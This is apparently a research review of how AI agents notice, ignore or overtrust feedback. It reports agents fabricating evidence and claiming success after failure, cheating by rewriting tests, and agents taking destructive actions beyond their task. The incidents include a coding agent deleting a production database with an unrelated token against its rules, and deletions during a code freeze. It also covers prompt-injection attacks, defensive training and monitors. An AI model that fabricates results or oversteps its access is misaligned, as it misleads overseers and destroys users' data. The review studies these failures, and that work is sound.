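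Some newer benchmarks measure separately whether agents notice errors and whether they repair them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) returns GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and other models to states from their own failed runs. The agent receives the recorded history but no warning that anything is wrong, and has up to 100 more steps. The benchmark records whether the agent explicitly recognises a problem and how much of the task it completes. An agent that recognises the problem, tries to fix it and fails probably lacks the skill, while one that never mentions it may have neglected the evidence. The result can also depend on when awareness is measured. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) judges awareness from the agent's first thought after it takes over, so an agent that notices the error one step later counts as unaware.

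*Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that current desktop agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover from errors on their own. But when the experiment explicitly called for recovery, a model recovered accurately enough to close much of the gap, and the paper notes that this setting can only bring out abilities the model already has. So at least some agents seem to have been able to recover but did not try.

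### Clicks that change nothing

An agent that keeps clicking a button when the screen doesn't change is a fairly clear case of neglect. Dong and colleagues set aside wrong verdicts and unclear cases, then classified the remaining 122 failures. In the largest category, with 36 runs (29.5%), the agent had a workable plan but repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. In one run on WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results" and did not change.

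They put another 20 runs (16.4%) in a separate category for agents that repeated themselves because they could not come up with an alternative. This separation is close to the distinction between neglect and lack of skill, but it is hard to apply. The two language models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately on the cause of failure (kappa 0.41), and more on whether the run had really failed (kappa 0.71).

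*OSReward* (2026) instead classes repetitive loops as reasoning and planning errors, in which the agent sees the screen correctly. Its perception errors include failing to notice loading states and error pop-ups. The 27 clicks would probably be a planning error under this scheme and a feedback error under the other, so a low rate of perception errors does not mean that agents pay attention to the screen.

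*BrowserForge* (2026) reports that a small web agent with 4 billion parameters clicked the same point at least four times, without any change in the page, in 29 of 100 sampled runs. The similarity to 29.5% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of genuine failures, not of sampled runs. The paper also counts repeated use of the back button (22%) and runs that end in a series of scrolls (20%), and concludes that 71% of runs involved unproductive repetition. Going back and scrolling usually change what is on the screen, so these cases are weaker evidence that the agent neglected feedback.

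Simple rules for detecting loops can also miss them. In an example from *MatToolBench* (2026), an agent built on the model Doubao-seed-1-8 had to open a file in materials science software. It alternated between two entries in the import dialog until it ran out of steps, and the screens at steps 45 and 49 were identical. A rule that flags the same click several times in a row would not detect this.

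Repeating a click can be reasonable when a page is slow to respond. *GUITester* (2026), which uses agents to look for defects in apps, found that two agents repeated the same action on unresponsive elements until the system ended the run. They could not distinguish an action whose effect was delayed from one that would have no effect. Ending runs this way also lowers the measured rate of repetition. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), repeats made up 21% of one agent's actions and 19% of another's, even though both agents stopped if they repeated an action more than three times on the same page.

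### Misused tool output and unfaithful actions

Some agents call tools as functions instead of clicking, so they receive results as text and don't have to interpret a screen, but they can still misuse the results. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for the first part of the task that went wrong in 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The tasks covered airline and retail customer service, customer relationship management, file management and medical records. One of their six categories is for agents that got the right tool output but processed it incorrectly, such as an agent that collected all the relevant handling times and then miscalculated the average.

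The paper attributes 25% of GPT-4.1's airline failures, 67% of its retail failures and 33% of its customer management failures to this category. These figures cannot all be right, because the paper also attributes 45% of the retail failures and 83% of the customer management failures to running out of turns or tokens. Each failure has only one category, yet both totals exceed 100%. In the paper's table of counts, which is more consistent, this category accounts for 42% of airline failures, 45% of retail failures, 17% of customer management failures, and 14 of 53 failures (26%) across all five domains.

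The model consistently got the failed operation right when the researchers gave it only the information it needed. They conclude that other material in the input had distracted it. The agent tried to use the output, so it failed to understand the feedback rather than neglecting it. The study has no repair rate because the researchers did not count errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. Some other failures began with incomplete feedback. The medical tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and agents often didn't realise there was more.

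*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a category closer to neglect. It sorts actions based on invented or misread information into those unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of the run and to what the agent currently observes. It tests a model by freezing a run just before a decision where agents tend to go wrong and asking for the next action, which another model then judges. In one case, an agent in TheAgentCompany's simulated firm had to send Mark Johnson a message about his password. It tried to open his chat but failed, and the screen still showed the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's information to Mike.

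When the environment had not changed as expected, models acted unfaithfully in 21% to 56% of cases, compared with 19% to 40% when the history contained an explicit error. Both ranges leave out two DeepSeek models that did not complete the tests. Nine of the eleven remaining models did worse without the expected change than with an explicit error. This suggests that an unchanged page is easier to overlook than an error message, although the test cases differed in other ways too.

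Zhang and colleagues selected the moments for their difficulty, so these rates don't estimate how often agents neglect observations in ordinary use. They also tested only the next action, so an agent that would have noticed its mistake one step later still counts as unfaithful. The judge agreed with human labels in about 76% of cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Training may affect whether an agent changes course after a useless result. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. They then compared two of the trained agents on a search task that both failed at first. The agent trained on search made its queries more specific and recovered, while the one trained on household tasks kept issuing nearly identical searches and getting the same results. Failures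 they labeled "confirmation bias" made up more than 10% of failures in every setting, but that label also covers agents that were overconfident and did not check their work.

### Faults that a careful user can work around

Newer models still have trouble recovering when a website malfunctions. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a deliberate fault. The faults included clicks that had no effect, temporary server errors and false "Saved" messages. Each fault was detectable and left the task possible to complete.

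Six agents read the pages as text, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The faults lowered their success rates by 18 to 28 percentage points, and each agent failed 40% to 68% of the tasks it had completed on the normal site. When people tried 140 of the tasks, the faults lowered their success rate by 10 points on the first attempt and about 6 when they repeated the task, so most of the faults were not especially hard to work around.

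In 75% of the classified failures, these agents ended the run with a required change still missing. The share falls to about 66% if the 250 failed runs that fit no category are included. In many of these failures, the agent did not ignore any feedback. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged confirmation and stopped. Nothing in its input contradicted the confirmation, and it would have had to look at the order again to discover the problem.

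When the same models worked from screenshots alone, repeated clicks accounted for 72% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 63% of Claude Opus 4.7's. With text, only 3% and 25% of their failures were runs in which the agent never declared the task finished, a broader category that includes repeated clicking. Yin and colleagues attribute the loops to agents often being unable to operate the page, and the screenshot agents also did much worse on the normal sites. A loop may therefore begin with a missed click rather than inattention, though the agent still fails to react when the page stays the same. GPT-5.4 was an exception. Even with screenshots, it ended 66% of its failed runs too early.

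## When feedback should not be trusted

Agents should sometimes disregard feedback, and how often depends on how reliable the source is. The agents that accepted a forged confirmation in the tests by Yin and colleagues should have doubted it. An attacker may also have hidden commands in a web page that the agent reads. Feedback can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. Some software tests fail at random, and web pages go out of date. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a tool's response can be missing, delayed or inconsistent with the system's real state.

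### How far one failing test should move an agent

Suppose an agent's plan has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong plan fails the test 95% of the time. Let $f$ be the share of correct plans that fail the test anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the plan is wrong after one failure is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.95\times 0.10}{0.95\times 0.10+f\times 0.90}.$$

If correct plans fail the test 20% of the time, the probability that a plan is wrong after a failing test is $0.095/0.275$, or about 35%. If they fail 2% of the time, it is $0.095/0.113$, or about 84%. So after the same failing test, the plan is probably right in the first project and probably wrong in the second. Even in the first project, the agent should not ignore the result, because the probability that the plan is wrong has more than tripled from 10%.

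Running the test again is often the easiest way to find out more. The table is based on the assumption that random failures are independent from one run to the next.

| Correct plans that fail | Chance the plan is wrong after one failure | If the second run also fails | If the second run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 71% | 3% |
| 2% | 84% | 99.6% | 21% |

Running the test again does not help if the test is faulty, like some that agents wrote for themselves in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. A correct plan will then fail every time, so the agent has to read the test or find other evidence. Agents also rarely know $f$ and would have to estimate it from earlier results.

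### Acting on misleading evidence

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents trust information from their environment too readily. In its benchmark, EnvTrustBench, an agent comes across a plausible but false claim while doing an ordinary task. Agents acted on the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

Each case starts with a scenario describing a job, a decision that misleading evidence could influence, and a way to check that evidence. An automated generator turns the scenario into working files, a simulated outside environment, an instruction for the agent and a scoring program. The scoring program checks which path the agent took and whether it relied on the false claim. The researchers kept a case only if a program could detect the correct path, the false path and the opportunity to check. They generated five cases for each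 of 11 scenarios and ran each case five times on 14 combinations of model and harness.

In one scenario, the agent has to repair a failing software build. The build request, the test contract and the project's configuration all support the setting `BUILD_TARGET=stable`, but in one version a diagnostic script reports that this setting failed validation and recommends `ci-legacy-shim` instead. Agents followed the false recommendation in about 69% of this scenario's runs. An agent that had learned always to act on test output would follow it every time.

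All 3,850 runs contained a false claim, so an agent that ignored every such claim would get a perfect score. A low error rate on EnvTrustBench could therefore come from good judgement or from inattention. The benchmark also lacks a baseline for how often the agents would have gone wrong without the claim. The generator used the results of each round to guide the next, which may have made later cases more misleading. Sheng and colleagues describe the rates as results of controlled stress tests, not estimates of how often deployed agents fail.

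Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code harness had the lowest average error rate, 55.3%, compared with 88.7% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Claude's rate varied widely by scenario. It followed the false claim in every run about choosing a login library or a billing record, but in only 4% of runs about replacing a credential and in none about deciding on a database migration. Claude may have been more careful when the false claim called for a risky operation. GPT-5.5 followed the false claim in every run of both the migration and credential scenarios.

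One of the migration cases shows that Claude was not simply inattentive. A downloaded script was presented as the current handover and would have overwritten the decision file with an order to migrate. In all five attempts, Claude read the script, worked out what running it would do, and looked for a current record authorising the change. It found none and approved only a dry run.

The harness also matters. Qwen3.6-Plus followed the false claim in 67.3% of runs in Codex and 89.5% in OpenClaw. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more, but their comparison of harnesses leaves out Codex and Gemini CLI, the two in which Qwen did best. They also inspected the source code of four harnesses. All four could block risky commands, but none forced the agent to check whether a claim was current or came from an authoritative source.

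### Wrong results from the agent's own tools

Some reliance on tools is sensible, because an agent calls a tool to learn something or to do a calculation it might get wrong. To separate this from overreliance, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a model could answer correctly without a tool, altered the tool's response, and counted how often the model gave the altered answer.

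When the errors were plausible, this happened across 14 models on 56.4% of such questions with web search, 33.5% with a program that ran code, and 26.8% with a second model that summarised documents. A smaller test of search with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave rates between 33% and 40%.

Accepting a search result can be reasonable when the answer may have changed since the model's training. But the average acceptance rate stayed above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II when given altered search results.

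The agents adopted wrong calculations less often when the sign had changed. They adopted unrelated search answers on 12.6% of all questions, compared with 68.0% for plausible ones. Many also noticed a problem but did not act on it. When Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong calculation in its thinking mode, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and included the correct value in 64%.

How a result reaches a model can also affect whether the model adopts it. Six models adopted a wrong calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from their own tool call, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The models' access to the tool also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the result may not fully explain the gap. There was little difference for search results or summaries.

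### Guidance and tools that stop working

Instructions can also be out of date. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MIRAGE, which is unrelated to the hallucination benchmark MIRAGE-Bench. MIRAGE gives agents manuals, demonstrations, retrieved examples or notes from earlier runs that may be incomplete, outdated or meant for a different situation. In navigation, cooking and game tasks, the researchers varied how accurate and relevant this guidance was. They also tested web tasks with noisy or vague instructions taken from demonstrations. They report critical failures under imperfect guidance, so agents' difficulty in judging sources extends beyond tool output to advice meant to help them.

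A source can also be reliable at first and then stop working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. In a 90-turn session, the working group could change without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65. Calls to the other groups returned only a failure notice.

When the group of working tools changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed the task in 87% of turns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66%, MiMo-V2.5 in 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 39%. Gemini called none of the working tools in 57% of turns, even though its calls kept failing. A few failures are unavoidable after a change, but they can't explain more than half of about 25 turns.

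Ye's main score multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 did badly, averaging 0.14, because it kept calling other groups alongside the right one. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.25, even if it completes every task. Calling several tools is less efficient, but it is a reasonable precaution when any of them may stop working.

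When told to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure, GPT-5.5 scored 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.74 (up from 0.38), but the other two models barely improved. The rule suits this test because one failure shows that a whole group of tools is currently useless. If tools failed at random, the rule would make an agent abandon good ones.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game with random errors. The agent sees a partly wrong map, its moves sometimes fail, and conditions change every 25 steps. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, and Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. Some agents held on to early guesses about the rules or failed to adjust after a change. Because the game combines many difficulties, the win rates don't show how many losses were due to unreliable feedback.

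### Resisting injected commands without missing warnings

Developers have a strong reason to train models to distrust tool output. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts a command in a web page, email or document, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. A common defence is to train the model to treat tool output as data, not instructions. SecAlign, for example, trains the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys an injected command.

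This training may also make a model less willing to act on legitimate guidance. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAISED* that the training repeatedly penalises following directions in tool output and gives the model much less practice in following legitimate ones. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and completes the change, but the model given this training stops and asks the user for the code.

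They measured both sides of the trade-off on two benchmarks. AgentDyn is more relevant because its tasks can require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in outside content. The table gives results for Google's Gemma-4-12B, with task completion measured without an attack.

| Version of the model | Attacks that succeed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeed, AgentDyn | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
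|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained with SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| Trained with RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

SecAlign++ stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered task completion on AgentDyn by 16 percentage points. On five other tests of ordinary tool use, it did about as well as the original model or better, which fits the idea that it specifically discourages acting on guidance from tools. The drop also depends on the model. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, SecAlign++ lowered task completion by less than three points on AgentDyn and did not lower it on AgentDojo.

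RAISED avoids most of the cost by using the original model as the teacher. The trained copy reads a run with or without an injected command and learns to minimise

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big).$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's probability distribution for the next token (a word or part of one) when it reads the clean run, and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)$ is the copy's distribution when it reads the clean or altered run. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The copy learns to behave as if the injected text were absent and all the legitimate tool output were still there. It also inherits the original model's mistakes, so if the original neglects genuine warnings, the copy probably will too.

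Defensive training can also make a model less likely to report an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, asked Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained with SecAlign to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the 4,300 injected commands, but the original flagged 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version flagged only 54.6%. Without a false-alarm rate, it's unclear whether the trained model had become worse at recognising attacks or just less inclined to report them.

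The largest reported drops in task completion come from small, older models. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that SecAlign training cut task completion from 86.6% to 63.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 50.5% to 1.0% for Mistral 7B. Many of these agents failed at the first step, before receiving any tool output, so the training had damaged their general ability to use tools. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on Llama 3.1 8B, completed 85.6% of tasks, one point below the Llama 3 8B baseline.

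Filters that remove suspicious text before the model reads it have a similar problem. *CausalArmor* (2026) notes that they can delete information the task needs. A genuine warning might then never reach the agent.

Researchers have measured parts of the trade-off, including lost task completion and less reporting of attacks. None of these experiments measured how defensive training affects an agent's response to a stop order inside tool output, or to a genuine warning against its current plan, such as a log entry showing that the backup it is about to restore is damaged.

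Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can solve the problem. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. An agent with a rule to reject such claims will block genuine approvals, and an agent with a rule to accept them will let forged ones through. Their argument applies only when the agent cannot check the claim. An agent that can look up the approval in a trusted system does not need either rule.

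### Neglect and credulity in the same models

Some models that neglect useful information also act on false information. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b often left planted solutions unused, but it adopted plausible wrong answers from search 77% of the time and wrong calculations 58% of the time. In Ye's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called none of the working tools in 34% of turns after a change to an unfamiliar group of tools. It also followed misleading claims in 94% to 96% of its EnvTrustBench runs, depending on the harness.

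A possible explanation is that agents use information when it fits what they are currently doing, whether or not it is reliable. They may therefore accept a false search result because it answers their question, but ignore a useful file because nobody mentioned it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests that agents sometimes resist an injected command only because it has little to do with their task, so some apparent security may be neglect. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), procedural guidance helped eight agents investigate better, but the improvement did not carry over to their decisions when the evidence contradicted first impressions.

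The explanation is untested, and the comparisons combine different tasks. A direct test would place true and false versions of the same message at the same point in a run and vary how well they fit the agent's current step. It would also need to include the leading models of late 2026, which none of these studies tested.

### What calibrated use would look like

A calibrated agent changes course often when feedback is right and seldom when it is wrong. Measuring this requires both kinds of feedback, which Yang and colleagues used when they tested extra instructions on six models:

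| Extra instruction | Search: accuracy with correct results | Search: wrong answers adopted | Code: accuracy with correct results | Code: wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |

Asking models to compare search results with their own knowledge made them reject more false answers but lowered their accuracy when the results were correct. Asking them to check conflicts reduced their credulity by only about five points, but did not lower that accuracy.

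The right response also depends on what each mistake would cost. If $p$ is the chance that the plan is wrong, $L_w$ the loss from continuing with a wrong plan and $L_s$ the loss from abandoning a correct one, the agent should change course when

$$p>\frac{L_s}{L_s+L_w}.$$

If wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping would cause equal losses, the agent should abandon its plan only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50%. At 35% it should keep the plan, though it should still run the test again if that is easy. If continuing could destroy data and pausing would take a few minutes, the threshold may be below 1%. A doubtful warning can then justify a pause, even though it would not justify taking the action it recommends.

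A check is evidence only about what it covers. In one *AgentAbstain* (2026) case, Gemini 3 Flash had to judge conflicting evidence about where events took place. It called a verification tool that does not assess whether locations are plausible, then reported that the timestamps had been verified and fully agreed.

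## False reports and damage after an unresolved error

A person who gives an agent a long task usually reads its final message and few of the steps before it. If the agent leaves an error unresolved and then reports success, the person doesn't learn about the error and has no reason to correct the agent. People may then build further work on a result that does not exist.

Some false reports are honest mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably took the online shop's forged confirmation as real when it reported that it had returned the item. But the verifying agent that called its distances "simulated" had evidence to the contrary and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent can also invent evidence, for example by writing out results for a test that it never ran. In all these cases, the user may get the same message that the task is done.

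### Made-up evidence in terminal runs

Zhao and colleagues found "fabricated success" in 26% of their 1,184 failed terminal runs, meaning that the agent claimed results or completion and backed the claim with fake evidence. Fabrication was the main behaviour after lock-in for only 15% of the failed runs. In 41% of the runs with fabrication, the agent also did something else unproductive, such as repeating a failed approach.

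In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. The median case began on that step. Since lock-in never precedes the decisive error, in most of these runs the decisive error came before the fabrication or on the same step. Fabrication therefore probably does not start most failures.

Zhao and colleagues go further and call fabrication a response to unrecoverable failure rather than a cause of it. The timing does not establish this, because an agent that invents a passing result has usually stopped trying to get a real one. Suppose an agent could still fix its code at step 12 but makes up a test result instead. No correct recovery follows, so the annotators place lock-in at step 12 or earlier. The fabrication caused the lock-in but is still counted in the 84%.

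This could apply to many runs. If fabrication began before lock-in in 16% of cases and the median start fell exactly on lock-in, it must have begun on the lock-in step in at least 34%. In the 16% where it began earlier, or about 49 runs, the fabrication could also have prevented a recovery.

The agent cannot know that lock-in has passed either, because annotators identify it in hindsight. A more modest explanation is that the agent gets stuck, cannot produce the required output, and writes something that looks like it. Lock-in and fabrication would then occur close together even if the agent never judged that the run was lost. Researchers could test this by returning agents to the step before a fabrication and asking some of them for an honest account of what had failed. If those agents repaired more errors than the others, fabrication had been preventing some recoveries.

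An agent that invents a result may have noticed the error, so the 26% does not measure how often agents neglect feedback. The annotators recorded whether agents explicitly recognised that a run had gone wrong, but the paper does not report how often this happened in the runs with fabrication.

### What a claim of success is worth

Of the 1,794 terminal runs, 610 (34%) succeeded. Suppose that every successful agent claimed success, and that among the failed runs only the 308 with fabrication ended in such a claim. The chance that a claim is true would then be

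$$P(\text{solved}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{610}{610+308}\approx 0.66.$$

Agents that wrongly believed they had succeeded would lower this figure. If every failed run ended in a claim of success, the figure would drop to 34%, and an overseer would learn nothing from these claims.

As agents improve, false claims of success become rarer, even if agents fabricate success in the same share of their failures. If an agent solves 90% of its tasks and fabricates success in 26% of its failures, about one in 36 of its success claims is false. Whether to check a claim then depends on the stakes. A check that reliably exposes false claims is worth at most the probability that the claim is false times the loss from accepting a false one. This limit is about a third of the loss in the first example and 3% in the second. An overseer may also stop checking after reading thirty true reports in a row.

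An alternative to relying on the agent's report is to have a second model read the run. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 600 runs, half of them failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of each run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether lock-in had already occurred. When it flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs it should have flagged. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given the task's main requirements.

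Giving the monitor the requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them. The share of these errors that the monitor caught rose from 3% to 22%, and the share for false premises rose from 15% to 32%. The share for obstacles in the environment hardly changed (38% to 42%), probably because those show up in the agent's own behaviour. An agent that has ignored a requirement can look just like one that is doing well, so a monitor that has not been given the requirement has little evidence of the error. A person who reads an agent's summary without rereading the original request probably has the same problem.

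### Why cheating is a different fault

The seven models in the terminal runs date from 2025. The security company Gray Swan has published figures on a related fault, cheating, for some of the leading models of late 2026. It tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

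An agent that rewrites a failing test so that it always passes has cheated, but it noticed the failure, understood it and responded to it. An agent that neglects feedback carries on as if the test had never failed. It may cheat less, since an agent that never looks at its test results won't know there is a failing test to rewrite. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% therefore doesn't show that the model takes nearly all errors into account, or that it reports unfinished work truthfully in the other 99.2% of runs.

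The two faults can look identical to the user, because both agents may report that the work is finished, but the remedies differ. Making an error message more prominent could help an agent that overlooked it, but not one that is willing to rewrite the test, because that agent has already read the message.

### Four cases of deleted data

False reports hide damage, and agents in real use have also caused damage directly. In the best-documented cases, the agent had seen an error before it deleted anything and had responded to it, but it had no warning about the deletion itself.

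| Case | Error, warning or order before the deletion | Did it reach the agent? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | a credential mismatch, but no warning about the deletion | the mismatch did | tried to fix the mismatch by deleting storage |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | a script that could not update a copy, but no known warning about links | the script's limitation did | wrote its own script, which followed the links |
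| Law professor's notes, November 2026 | not established | not established | deleted files during a renumbering job |
| Replit database, July 2025 | a code freeze | not established | deleted a database during the freeze |

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

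The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

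Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request. It also shows that a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent's request went directly to the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the rest. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, they only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the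 data was recovered two days after the deletion.

The agent tried to fix the credential mismatch by deleting the volume, which it falsely believed would affect only the test environment. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any message that contradicted this belief before the deletion. The agent could have checked the belief, so its mistake resembles the false premises in the terminal runs more than the ignored signals.

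The agent disregarded an instruction. Its rules prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The purpose of this rule clearly extends to deleting a database, although its literal wording covers only the version control program Git and not a request to a hosting company. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice and that the systems an agent can reach have to enforce limits themselves. Information about possible victims may not restrain a model either. The UK AI Security Institute found, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that telling a model its target was a real person did not lower its attack rate.

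#### The 48,000 files

The September case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a Windows computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, and that the agent completed most of its other tasks successfully. The fullest description of the deletion is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, which is in Russian.

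The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted files there, including much of the local Git history. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

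The agent did respond to the old script's limitation. Antipov reports no warning about the links, and the agent had little chance to receive one once the new script was running, because an agent normally reads a command's output after the command has finished. This script ran for 103 seconds and deleted about 540 files a second, so the files were probably already gone when the agent first saw anything that could have contradicted its plan.

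The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, and said that it had broken something. It may have learned of the damage from the log, since the script had deleted more than seven times as many files as the old mirror contained. Under the scheme used for the terminal runs, this would count as late feedback, followed here by a truthful report rather than fabricated success.

The evidence is thin, however. These accounts all rely on the developer's own Reddit post, which the developer has since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* points out. Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost.

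#### The law professor's notes and the Replit database

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his whole current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox. The task and the loss don't show whether Claude saw a warning first. Its apology blamed "my own carelessness", which would fit equally well if Claude had ignored a warning, misread one or never received one. The apology began by telling Baude he was right to be angry, so he had probably already complained. Unlike the message about the 48,000 files, it is not evidence that the agent volunteered the bad news.

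According to Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, Replit's agent, which builds software for users, destroyed the database of a software company's founder during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. A freeze is an order from people, so this case is closer than the others to a failed correction. But the agent would have known about the freeze only if the order was in its input, and compaction may have removed it. To tell whether the agent disregarded the order or the order was missing from its input, an investigator would need the text the model received just before it acted.

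### When the repair does the damage

An agent can do more harm by reacting to a small error than by ignoring it. If the PocketOS agent had left the credential mismatch alone, its task might have failed, but the database would have survived. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted 87 tables after receiving a warning about a database's structure. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo its own error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

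All of these agents would count as responsive in a study that measures how often agents respond to errors, because they noticed the feedback and changed their actions. The damage came from what they did next. Training an agent to react to every error without also teaching it when to ask could therefore make such accidents more common.

As with doubtful feedback, whether an agent should make a repair that it cannot undo depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose asking a person causes a delay of ten minutes, and a mistaken deletion causes a 30-hour outage like the one at PocketOS. Counting only lost time, the agent should go ahead without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below

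$$\frac{10}{30\times 60}\approx 0.6\%.$$

By its own later account, the PocketOS agent had guessed.

Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The Opus 5 case fits this, but the agent that deleted the 48,000 files stopped and reported what it had done. Futurism describes a similar case, in which Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent stopped and told him that its script had deleted a folder of family photos.

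### Commands that suppress their own warnings

The Davidov case also shows how an agent can prevent feedback from reaching it. The agent believed a folder was empty, and its script used `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder whatever it contains. The safer command `rmdir` deletes only empty folders and returns an error for any other. It would have left the photos in place, and the error would have shown that the folder was not empty.

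A command written by Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code went wrong in a similar way. As The CyberSec Guru, a security site, describes it, Udaya Kumar P L was using the agent to maintain a project that preserves historical inscriptions from Bengaluru. The job was to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. The important part of the agent's command was

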